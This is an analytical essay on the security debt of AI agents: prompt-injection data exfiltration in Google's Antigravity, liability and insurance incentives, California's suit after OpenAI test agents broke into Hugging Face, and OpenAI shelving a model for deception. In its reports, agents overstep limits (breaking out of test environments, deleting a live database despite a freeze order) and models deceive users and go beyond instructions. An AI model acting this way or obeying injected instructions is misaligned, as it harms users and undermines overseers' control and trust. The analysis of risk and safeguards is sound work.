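Security debt grew even though companies became slightly faster at fixing flaws. About 42% of flaws stay open long enough to become debt, and 10% are still open after five years. Code from outside suppliers accounts for 9% of all security debt but 66% of critical debt. This code is hard to repair because one outside component often relies on another, and updating the second can break the first.

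Veracode benefits from alarming figures, and some of its measures make the problem look larger than it is. An organisation counts as having debt if any of its applications has even one old flaw, so a bank with 500 applications will almost always qualify. Companies that test more also find more flaws. The data cover 1.6 million applications tested through Veracode's platform, and these may not be typical of software in general.

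None of these figures measures the security debt that companies take on when they use agents. Veracode's scanners check for outdated components and flaws in code. An agent that can read a mailbox and send email may have neither problem and still be able to leak the mailbox's contents. A company could therefore have a clean scan even if it has many agent connections that nobody has reviewed.

### Principal, interest and the backlog

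A backlog of weaknesses changes from one period to the next according to a simple formula, where B is the backlog, N the number of new weaknesses and F the number fixed:

next B = B + N − F

The principal is what it would cost to fix everything in the backlog. The interest is the expected loss while the weaknesses stay open.

Wysopal originally treated the expected loss as the debt itself. Veracode's *A Financial Model for Application Security Debt* (2011) describes a financial company with 100,000 records, a 15.5% yearly chance of a breach through SQL injection, and a cost of $248 per record, which gives an expected loss of $3.8 million a year. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Fixes to Wysopal’s Application Security Debt Metric* (2011) objected that this figure is the interest on the debt, and that the principal is the unbudgeted cost of repair. The distinction is useful because a company can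 estimate the cost of a repair fairly well but has little idea how likely a breach is.

Suppose a company connects its agents to 12 more systems every quarter but has enough staff to review only 8 (these figures and the ones below are invented). The backlog grows by 4 a quarter, so after two years 32 connections are unreviewed. If each has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $500,000 loss, the expected loss is $160,000 a year, which is the interest on the security debt. The principal is the $640,000 needed to review and secure all 32 connections at $20,000 each. Clearing the backlog pays for itself in 4 years if the company bears the whole loss. If most of the damage falls on customers and the company bears only a quarter, payback takes 16 years, and few managers would approve the work.

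To keep the backlog from returning once it is cleared, the company would also have to review four more connections every quarter, at a cost of $80,000, or connect fewer systems. The company may conclude from its own experience that neither is necessary, because a company with 32 unreviewed connections has about a 72% chance of getting through a year without a loss if the risks are independent.

The example assumes that risk rises in proportion to the number of weaknesses, an assumption questioned on the Shostack blog. Wysopal's method gives an application with five SQL injection flaws almost four times the expected loss of one with a single SQL injection flaw and four rarer flaws, although an attacker needs only one way in. If each of the 32 connections alone would expose the same customer database, reviewing 31 of them would achieve little. The estimate can also be too low, because each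 new outbound channel adds a way for private data to leave from every source already connected.

### A debt that nobody can repay

A programmer can permanently fix an SQL injection flaw by rewriting the faulty command, but a vendor defending against prompt injection has to keep retraining its model, adding filters and closing outbound channels as attackers adapt. This security debt remains as long as the agent reads strangers' text and acts on it. Eliminating it would mean removing that capability, which the vendor won't do if the capability is non-negotiable.

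Suppose no review can make one of the company's connections permanently safe. Having staff monitor it and test it against new attacks costs $2,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a loss from 1% to 0.3%. The expected yearly loss falls from $5,000 to $1,500, so the work saves $3,500 and is worth doing. A company that bears a quarter of the loss would save only $875, less than the work costs, and would skip it. The company that does the work still faces an expected loss of $1,500 every year it keeps the connection.

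Geer and Wysopal describe a similar problem with software that is too widely installed to replace. Engineers can only add protective software on top, which gives attackers more to attack. Microsoft escaped one such debt by rebuilding its IIS web server from scratch, and reports of new vulnerabilities fell sharply. The nearest equivalent for agents would be a design such as CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text from determining the agent's actions but makes a general-purpose agent less flexible.

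Attackers also set the interest rate and can raise it without warning. If they became five times as active, the 32 connections would cost $800,000 a year, and clearing them would pay for itself in less than ten months. But with staff for only 8 reviews a quarter, the company would need a year to catch up even if it stopped adding connections. Geer and Wysopal warn that companies that keep rolling their debt over risk this kind of "rate shock."

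The rate can also fall. OpenAI's training cut its model's failure rate on indirect attacks about eighteenfold between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. If the expected loss on each connection fell as much, reviewing the backlog would take 72 years to recover its cost. A company that expects a far more resistant model next year may have good reason to delay the review. Delay is harder to justify for connections where the main danger is a mistake by the agent, such as deleting the wrong records, because resistance to attackers doesn't prevent such mistakes.

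### Known issues in Google's Antigravity

Google released Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in agent, in November 2025. The agent can read a programmer's files, run commands and open web pages. In *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, Willison (2025) describes how the security company PromptArmor used a web page with hidden instructions to make the agent steal a programmer's credentials. Google's page for bug hunters listed data leakage through prompt injection and running an attacker's code as known issues. Researchers who reported either could not claim a reward, though Google said it was working on fixes. PromptArmor's own *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* reports that Google's approach was to give users a disclaimer about the risks.

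Google inherited some of this debt when it developed Antigravity from Windsurf, an earlier editor whose code it had licensed in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reports that flaws the blog had disclosed to Windsurf in May 2025 were still present in Antigravity. Allman cites the software consultant Steve McConnell's observation that debt becomes more attractive near the end of a system's life, because it disappears with the system. Windsurf's flaws instead carried over into another company's product.

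The listing doesn't prove that Google was indifferent, since companies rarely pay for reports of bugs they already know about, and a public list at least warns users. Embrace The Red guessed that the launch had caught Google's security team off guard, in which case nobody may have weighed the product's value against the danger. But while Google worked on fixing the leaks, it kept selling the agent with its ability to read web pages and run commands.

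Google has since repaired some flaws and added protections. In January 2026 Pillar Security reported a way around Secure Mode, the strictest setting, which isolates commands and limits network access. CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* reports that Google patched the flaw on 28 February and paid a bounty. The blogger DeepakNess describes another update that let Mac users run the agent's commands in a sandbox, but Google left the option off by default.

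The leaks continued into the summer. On 17 June, *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) described an attack that extracted data by combining the agent's web access, terminal and image display. Version 2.1.1 followed five days later. According to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, the update included security fixes, and the agent now asks before opening certain sensitive folders when strict mode is on.

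The flaws Embrace The Red had reported to Windsurf also included data leaks through images. If the June 2026 attack used the same flaw, that flaw had been open for over a year and would count as security debt by Veracode's definition.

Google's treatment of the two kinds of flaw fits the distinction between repaying a debt and servicing it. The hole in Secure Mode had a definite fix. The leaks in the default mode came from a combination of capabilities that programmers want, so Google blocked individual routes for leaks and offered stricter settings to users willing to accept them.

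### Contract terms and liability law

Wysopal's 2011 model applied only to companies that run software and suffer the breaches themselves. He told vendors without breach costs or liability that they had transferred most of their "security debt" to their customers. Contracts are one way to do this. Geer and Wysopal sum up the typical software licence as "It is not our fault", and add that courts have tended to enforce such terms against users who accepted them.

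OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use for individuals capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the customer had paid for the service over the previous 12 months. A customer on a $20-a-month plan could recover at most $240. If an agent's failure cost that customer $5,000, OpenAI would cover less than 5% of the loss. Consumer law overrides such caps in some countries, and large companies can negotiate better terms.

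A contract that caps a vendor's liability binds only the people who accept it. When an agent leaks the emails in a mailbox, the people who wrote to its owner haven't accepted the cap and may be able to sue the vendor. But each may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit, and it can be hard to prove whether the vendor, the mailbox's owner or the maker of a connected app was careless.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will change who pays for some losses. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so victims don't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract. They can also be liable for failing to supply a security update that was within their control, a rule that applies directly to security debt.

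The directive covers only injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. A family could claim for photographs that an agent deleted but not for letters it leaked, though privacy law may give them a separate claim. A company whose customer records an agent deleted could not claim under the directive. The directive therefore increases the vendor's share of the losses from some damaging actions, but not from most data theft.

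### What insurance does to the incentive

Insurance can weaken or strengthen a company's incentive to clear its backlog of unreviewed connections, depending on how the insurer sets the premium. If the premium ignores the backlog, a company that clears it pays for the work and gets no reduction in its premium. If the premium rises with every unreviewed connection, the company pays for the risk each year instead of only after a rare disaster, which makes the risk much harder to ignore.

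Insurers can charge for a risk in this way only if they can measure it. Geer and Wysopal proposed basing prices on the frequency of security incidents, which is easier to agree on than their severity. They also warned that when policyholders depend on the same software, one event can hit many of them at once. Insuring companies that use agents carries the same risk, since many of those agents run on the same model.

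In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers refuse to cover generative AI risks in general liability policies. The policyholder then bears any excluded loss. This gives a company using an agent more reason to review the agent's connections, but the vendor bears more of the loss only if such customers demand better terms or sue.

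A vendor that loses its own insurance cover bears more of any damages it owes, but only up to the value of its assets. A start-up with $2 million in assets can pay at most 4% of the loss from a $50 million theft, regardless of its legal liability. Exclusions may therefore have the weakest effect on the companies least able to pay for an accident. Compulsory insurance would address this if insurers were willing to sell it.

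### California's suit against OpenAI

States can act against harm that no customer sues over. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its safety practices. In July, agents the company was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance rules, which cover interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. He says the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

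*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's security practices. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to stronger safeguards.

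The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. If it treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, they would owe $400,000 together, which would hardly affect OpenAI's decisions. If it counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, they would owe $5 billion.

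California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. In the cost model, the risk of surrendering profits reduces what a vendor expects to gain by leaving a capability unrestricted. In the email example, the limits on recipients and links cost the vendor 5 a year and save it only 3.2, so it leaves them off. If the vendor saw a 40% chance of having to surrender the 5 it gained by doing so, its expected gain would fall to 3. That is less than the 3.2 the limits save, so it would adopt them even if its share of the loss stayed the same. California is also seeking a court order, which could require a change regardless of its cost.

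The suit is a limited test of liability for commercial agents because it concerns models under development rather than a capability that customers bought, and the penalties would not compensate anyone whose data an agent leaked. But a ruling that poorly controlled agents are a public nuisance could give states a way to act against products that endanger people other than their users. The deception claim could matter sooner, because any vendor that advertises its safeguards would have a reason to check its claims against its internal records.

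The table shows how various arrangements would affect the decision about the 32 connections if the backlog belonged to a vendor. All the amounts are invented. The second column shows how much the vendor would save each year by clearing the backlog, at a cost of $640,000.

| Arrangement | Yearly saving | Years to pay off |
|---|---|---|
| Liable for every loss, uninsured | $160,000 | 4 |
| Contract terms leave it 5% of losses | $8,000 | 80 |
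| Fully insured, premium ignores the backlog | 0 | Never |
| Fully insured, premium is 25% above the backlog's expected loss | $200,000 | 3.2 |
| Bears a quarter of losses and expects $60,000 a year in penalties | $100,000 | 6.4 |

### The case against heavier liability

Customers create much of the debt themselves. In the original example, the company chose to connect 12 systems a quarter but employed only enough staff to review 8. Its vendor cannot know which connections the company needs. If the vendor had to pay for every loss, the company would have even less reason to hire reviewers, and the vendor might protect itself by restricting careful and careless customers alike.

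Heavier liability could also drive useful products off the market. Suppose an agent is worth 100 a year to its customers, who pay 20 for it, and causes losses of 30 to other people. Society gains 70. If running the agent costs almost nothing, a vendor that had to pay for all the losses would lose 10 and might withdraw it. Normally the vendor could charge more, and customers would still be far better off with the agent. But it might not be able to if a foreign rival or an open-source assistant such as OpenClaw escaped the liability. Customers would then switch, and the risk would move to the product they switched to.

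Nobody knows the expected losses well enough to set damages or premiums accurately. A court that overestimates them would discourage vendors from offering agents that do more good than harm. Large vendors could survive such mistakes more easily than small ones, so heavier liability might leave customers with less choice.

Liability for known weaknesses can discourage companies from finding them or admitting that they have. Google warned programmers about leaks in Antigravity by listing them publicly, but in a lawsuit the list would also be evidence that Google knew about them. A company that expects to pay for every entry on such a list has a reason to test less and publish nothing. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by protecting companies that disclose a flaw promptly and penalising those that hide one. California's complaint about undisclosed incidents partly serves that purpose.

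These objections are strongest against making vendors pay for everything. They are weaker against making vendors liable for failing to take cheap precautions that only they can take, such as closing a known outbound channel for all their customers at once. Customers would still be responsible for the connections they choose. Anderson's comparison of banks is also evidence that liability doesn't always make a service more expensive. American banks bore more of the cost of disputed withdrawals than British banks did, but spent less on security.

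Even if vendors were fully liable, most of the security debt on valuable capabilities would remain. The vendor in the email example would limit recipients and links but would still let the agent read email from strangers.

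## Cases where a valuable capability was restricted

Companies have sometimes held back capabilities their customers wanted, and each such case is possible evidence against the thesis. A case counts heavily if the vendor gave up a capability people were paying for, no law or court required the restriction, and the restriction lasted. A short delay, or a limit on a capability few people used, counts for much less.

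### Microsoft's Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as an exclusive feature of its new Copilot+ PCs. Recall is a search tool rather than an agent. It regularly takes a picture of the screen and stores the pictures on the computer so that the owner can search them, for instance to find a half-remembered web page or slide. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) compared it to a photographic memory. An intruder could have used the pictures to read the owner's messages and bank statements. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that the early version kept the text from the pictures in a database that other programs on the PC could read.

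In June 2024 Microsoft switched Recall off by default and required owners to prove they were present before they could search their history. It also encrypted Recall's screenshots so that they unlock only when the owner signs in. On 13 June, five days before Copilot+ PCs went on sale, Microsoft postponed Recall so that volunteer testers would get it first. The PCs launched without their flagship feature (BetaNews, *Microsoft postpones Recall*). Microsoft released Recall to their owners in April 2025, still off by default.

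No regulator or court ordered Microsoft to restrict Recall. The company delayed the heavily advertised feature by ten months and left it off by default, which meant losing the users who never change default settings. It also decided that employers could block Recall on work computers but could not turn it on for employees.

Even so, the case is weaker evidence against the thesis than it first appears. People could buy and use a Copilot+ PC without Recall, so the feature did not define the product, even though Microsoft advertised it prominently. Microsoft also kept the risky capability, recording the screen, and added protections around it. The most likely victims were the people buying the computers, who could respond to the bad publicity by choosing a different one.

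### Restrictions imposed from outside

Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a browser called Comet with an agent that can shop in the user's Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the agent entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a customer should have the same access as the customer. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the agent from customers' Amazon accounts, but an appeals court soon paused the order.

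Perplexity went to court to keep the capability, as the thesis would predict. But Amazon also had money at stake, because it earns a lot from advertisements next to its search results, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest product is unlikely to respond to them. Amazon raised security concerns too, and these may be sincere. Still, the dispute shows that commercial value can motivate a restriction as well as prevent one, when the restriction protects another company's revenue.

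The US government went much further in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although a June executive order disclaims one.

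Anthropic lost sales of its best models for almost three weeks, so their commercial value did not protect them from an authority that could block them. But the thesis is about which restrictions vendors choose, and Anthropic had no choice about this one. Customers could also use its other models in the meantime.

The reason the withdrawal ended so quickly matters more. If Anthropic fixed a specific danger, the episode would show that a government can make a company repair its most valuable product. If officials relented because too many customers needed the models, it would show that commercial value limits governments as well. Outsiders have little evidence about which explanation is right because, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its framework for testing models.

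### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test, because no outside authority is known to have ordered it. The company had planned to release the model in October, and CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that it would have appeared in both ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

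*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. Unattended work is a large part of what companies pay for in an agent, so OpenAI gave up something customers wanted by cancelling the model.

But the loss was smaller than the value of that work, because OpenAI had released the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, only that month. Suppose a vendor's agents earn $500 million a week with the current model and would earn $520 million with a new one. Holding the new model back for six weeks costs the vendor $120 million. If releasing it would have caused $800 million in losses over that time and the vendor bears 20% of them, holding it back saves the vendor $160 million and is therefore more profitable. Taking the agents off the market for the same six weeks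 would cost $3 billion, so no vendor with those figures would do it.

OpenAI may have had less to lose than a comparison with the model's predecessor suggests. In early September it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). If capacity was still short in October, a better model would have attracted customers OpenAI could not serve.

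The model's faults would also have hurt paying customers. A company that leaves an agent working overnight has to be able to trust the agent's account of what it did, so an agent that deceives its user is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. Ray reports that Jain also said OpenAI wants its work on models to be safe inside the company as well as after release. OpenAI runs its models on its own systems, where it bears much of the damage they cause.

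Public pressure was unusually strong at the time. Siddiqui describes viral warnings from former researchers, resignations, and disclosures about agents that had coordinated to break out of their test environments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that a voluntary pause with rival companies was possible. A joint pause would have made restraint less commercially damaging, since customers could not have left for a competitor that carried on.

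OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. The gap lasted about a month after the planned launch, and OpenAI did not have to remove ChatGPT Work's access to files, apps or code. The decision is still good evidence that a vendor will voluntarily give up a launch when its own tests go badly. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that served its customers well but endangered everyone else.

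### Hacking

GPT-6 Astra came close to being such a model. On 1 September, two days before its release, OpenAI rated its hacking ability "Critical", a level no earlier model had reached. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists two abilities, either of which qualifies a model as Critical. The first is finding unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and building working attacks on them, all without human help. The second is planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

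OpenAI gave up development time to make the model safer. In August it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. It stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and held back certain larger training runs for longer. At the time, Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A pause could have let competitors gain on OpenAI at a bad time, though it may also have reassured investors.

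The safeguards also interfere with unattended work. OpenAI monitors all tool use when outside customers run Astra, at what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". The monitor sometimes pauses legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then have to review the action, and in the API the task stops. This is some of the best evidence against the thesis, because OpenAI knowingly disrupted unattended work, which its customers value. OpenAI also said it would keep adjusting the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

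OpenAI limited who could use Astra's hacking ability. At launch, it blocked ordinary customers from using the model to create exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) but allowed defensive tasks such as secure code review, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers could use it for more advanced work, with wider access planned through Daybreak, OpenAI's security programme. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that Daybreak was already offering another cyber model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to approved users in August.

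Two months after Astra's release, OpenAI introduced a stronger model for this market. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model as a tool for finding and confirming exploitable flaws within limits the researcher sets. Abdullahi's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) notes that only authorised security researchers can use it. OpenAI therefore sells the first capability that reached its Critical level, but only to customers it has checked.

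Approval keeps out casual criminals, but thieves can still steal an approved customer's account, and ordinary customers can try to trick the standard model. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of such tricks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters are supposed to catch some of the rest.

### Biological weapons and AI research

Developers treat help with biological weapons much more strictly than most risks from ordinary agents. Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards, quoted in *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, is a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI has applied its "High" safeguards for biology because its models might meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, though it had no definitive evidence that they could.

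Legitimate biologists sometimes need the information that these safeguards block. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) announced a special access programme that offers vetted life science customers a less restricted model. Biology therefore also has a tier for approved customers, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sells anyone help with making a weapon.

Customers can use Codex or Claude Code for AI research, such as writing training software or running machine learning experiments, without special approval. The fear is that AI systems will speed up the development of their successors until people can no longer supervise the process. No single request looks dangerous, and a request to speed up a training program might come from a hospital or from a company trying to automate its whole research staff.

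Developers have mainly tried to measure this ability and to control their own use of it. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had "saturated" most of its automated tests of autonomy, meaning the scores were too high to rule out the next danger level, so it surveyed 16 employees. According to a commenter on Manheim's post, 11 said the model could not replace an entry-level researcher within three months, while five said it could or probably could. Anthropic then interviewed only those five again. The commenter objected that this put more scrutiny on the inconvenient answers. Checking surprising answers can be reasonable, but Anthropic could have learned as much by questioning a few of the 11.

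| Ability | Ordinary customers | Approved customers | The developer itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Blocked | Help with weapons blocked, other biology less restricted | Tests of how much the model could help |
| Hacking | Defensive work such as secure code review | Finding flaws and building exploits | Tests of the model and of its own defences |
| AI research | Available through coding agents | No approval needed | Use of its strongest unreleased models |

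The larger the market for a capability, the more widely it is available. Help with building a biological weapon has no lawful market. Hacking has a profitable one, because companies already pay security specialists to break into their systems, but the customers are few enough to check. AI research is hard to separate from programming, which accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample.

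The severity of the possible harm predicts less well which capabilities get restricted. It would explain the strict rules for biology, since an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, but not why developers restrict AI research capabilities least, since losing control over AI research could be at least as harmful. However, experts disagree far more about whether that loss of control will happen, so a company might discount the risk and leave the capability unrestricted even with no revenue at stake.

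Defensive use may also explain why biology and hacking are treated differently. A security team that finds a flaw before criminals do can repair it, so giving defenders hacking capabilities may reduce total harm, whereas instructions for making a pathogen protect almost nobody. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits, which fits this explanation, although free credits are also a common way to win customers.

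Comparing chemical and biological weapons roughly controls for commercial value, because there is no lawful trade in help with either. Anthropic writes that it focuses mainly on biological risks because their consequences are the largest, so severity seems to have decided that priority. Manheim takes this focus as a sign that companies are neglecting chemical weapons. Another commenter argues that AI adds little to the danger of chemical weapons because the hard parts are obtaining controlled ingredients and working safely in a laboratory.

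Market size is therefore a better explanation than severity for who can get an ability, while severity better explains the effort put into safeguards. Three abilities are too few to establish this, especially since most of the evidence on hacking comes from one company. Persuasion would be a useful fourth ability to examine, because advertisers would pay well for it and it does little to protect anyone.

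### Keeping the strongest models for internal use

A company can also keep a dangerous model for its own staff instead of selling it. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the companies' public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, others want training to stop, and staff are debating whether future models should be kept internal.

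Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from customers who would misuse it and from strangers who would inject instructions into it. Fewer copies run, and their users can watch them more closely. The company also bears more of the damage when something goes wrong on its own computers, which gives it a reason to be careful.

But agents can do harm without being on sale. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an OpenAI test, and *Path to Astra* acknowledges that a model acting without authorisation is as much a danger in internal use as in products. OpenAI has since required models like Astra to pass an alignment test before its staff can use them. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Outsiders would also know less about a model that a company never had to describe to customers.

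Keeping a model internal would be only a partial commercial sacrifice, even if customers would pay billions for it. The company could still use the model in its own research and sell a safer product built with its help, while a rival without such a model would fall behind. If the company restricted its researchers' use as tightly as its customers', that would be much stronger evidence that danger had outweighed commercial value.

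### When vendors accept a restriction

In nearly every case, the company had a substitute that kept most of the revenue. Microsoft could sell computers without Recall, and OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra to sell when it shelved GPT-6.1. When the restricted version is much less useful, companies tend to make the restriction optional, as OpenAI did with Lockdown Mode. Comet's agent is the exception, since another shop is a poor substitute for Amazon, and Perplexity fought the restriction in court.

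Public alarm helped bring about the changes to Recall and probably influenced the decision on GPT-6.1. It seems to affect the timing and the default settings more than whether companies keep the capability. Alarm about agents was intense after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI responded with monitoring, pauses in training and a delayed release, but it kept selling agents.

Vendors also found it easier to restrict capabilities that harmed their paying customers. Buyers dislike a computer that exposes their messages or an agent that lies to them, so fixing these faults improves the product. Hacking mostly endangers strangers, so customers' interests alone cannot explain why OpenAI restricted it, but the company's own safety rules and fear of regulation might. Liability suits could give vendors more reason to prevent harm to strangers.

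An outside authority can restrict a valuable capability even when none of these conditions is met. The Commerce Department got Anthropic's best models withdrawn, and the judge in Amazon's case was willing to bar a capability that Perplexity was determined to keep. Neither restriction lasted long, though a veto can also affect products that a company has not yet launched.

These cases probably understate how often vendors restrict themselves, because reporters cover only public reversals. A manager who drops a risky feature from next year's plan doesn't announce it. Such a decision could count against the thesis only if the feature would have sold well and the company dropped it because of the danger. The evidence for both is usually in internal documents.

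## Where the remaining risk will concentrate

Suppose the number of people using the email assistant triples after its recipients and links are limited. If nothing else changes, the residual loss rises from $14 million a year to $42 million, of which $12 million is data theft and $30 million is damaging actions. Each user is as safe as before, but the total now exceeds the $30 million lost each year before the limits. Even an outbound limit that prevented every theft would only bring the total back to $30 million.

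Growth gives the vendor little extra reason to remove a capability. If use triples, blocking all sending prevents three times as much loss, but it also disappoints three times as many customers and so costs three times as much. Engineering costs, however, barely depend on the number of users. Suppose a check costs 2.5 a year to maintain and prevents half of the damaging actions. At the original scale, it saves a vendor that bears 20% of the loss only 1 a year, so the vendor doesn't build it. Once use has tripled, it saves 3 a year, so the vendor does. Growth therefore favours defences that leave the product intact, such as training and automated review.

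### A ranking by four factors

Four factors help predict where losses will remain. The first is the number of deployments, which multiplies the average loss from each one. The other three make a vendor more likely to leave a risk in place: the capability is central to the product, no cheap and effective limit exists, and outsiders bear much of the loss. The table scores each factor from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and adds the scores.

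| Where losses could occur | Number | Central to the product | No cheap limit | Loss on outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging actions inside permitted systems | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Harm to outsiders with no contract | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Coding agents with credentials and network access | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Third-party connections and add-ons | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Long unattended sessions | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
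| Users on default settings | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The scores are rough judgements, and a difference of one point means little. The rows also overlap. A coding agent that runs overnight on default settings with a malicious add-on belongs in at least four. The ranking leaves out how often attackers try and how much damage a single failure does, because nobody has reliable figures for either. It is therefore useful only for comparing deployments that could do serious harm.

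Damaging actions score 3 for the lack of a cheap limit because ordinary software can cap a payment but usually can't check whether the agent is paying the right person. Default settings score 1 because a vendor can change them for everybody at once. Unattended sessions score low on number because most agent turns still lasted under a minute in early 2026. If overnight work becomes ordinary, their total score will rise to 10, the same as coding agents.

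### The AIRQ review of 100 agents

The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), a review led by the security company Adversa AI, provides a partial check on this ranking. In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) scored 100 agents in ten classes. According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, reviewers use public evidence to rate each agent's attack surface (how easily an attacker could take it over), its blast radius (how much damage it could then do) and the strength of its defences. They score the default configuration, so a safeguard that customers have to switch on doesn't count.

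Coding agents and computer agents, which operate a whole desktop, had the largest attack surfaces, the largest blast radii and the weakest defences. Of the 100 agents, 98 combined all three capabilities in the lethal trifecta, so vendors have almost never given one up altogether. Among agents with a large attack surface, 40 had weak defences and only 11 had strong ones.

Neelou and colleagues recommend adding defences to the 40 weakly defended agents, because reducing the attack surface "would mean stripping the capability that makes the agent valuable". They treat what the product does as fixed, much as the thesis expects vendors to.

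Business process agents fit the thesis less well. They handle jobs such as customer support from start to finish and are sold for their power to act across a company's systems, yet they were among the best defended. In Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026), Neelou says that coding and computer agents are self-serve products that usually bypass a company's purchasing checks. Business agents tend to go through those checks, and many run on older platforms that already had access controls and audit logs. A valuable capability can evidently get strong protection if the buyer insists on it and the vendor already has the means to provide it.

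The headline AIRQ score is a poor guide to danger. With A for attack surface, B for blast radius and D for defences, the formula is

score = B × (A·D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

and a higher score is supposed to mean lower risk. Take a powerful, poorly defended agent with A = 8, B = 8 and D = 3. It scores 5.2, which Adversa AI labels "Low Risk". A modest agent with A = 4, B = 2 and adequate defences of D = 7 scores 2, or "Critical Risk". The formula rewards capability because the score is meant to show how much power a company can reasonably adopt. The three separate ratings are more informative.

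Those ratings have weaknesses too. Published flaws raise an agent's attack surface score, so a product that researchers have studied closely looks worse than an obscure one. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge this and advise readers to treat a clean record as a sign that nobody has looked. They also report that whether an agent executes tools explains 76% of the variation in blast radius, but code execution, file access and deployment access make up half of the blast radius score, so part of that relationship comes from how the score is defined. Their finding that a sandbox cuts residual risk by a factor of about 2.6 is also based on scores, not actual losses.

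### Damage inside permitted systems

A sandbox does little to restrain an agent whose job is to change live records. Neelou and colleagues judge that 38% of the agents they reviewed can complete an irreversible action before any monitoring could react. In their clearest example of a real loss from a coding agent, the agent deleted a company's live database with no attacker involved, despite an explicit order to freeze changes. Quieter damage may be worse, because an agent that slightly alters how a company calculates its sales figures could corrupt its reports for weeks before anyone notices.

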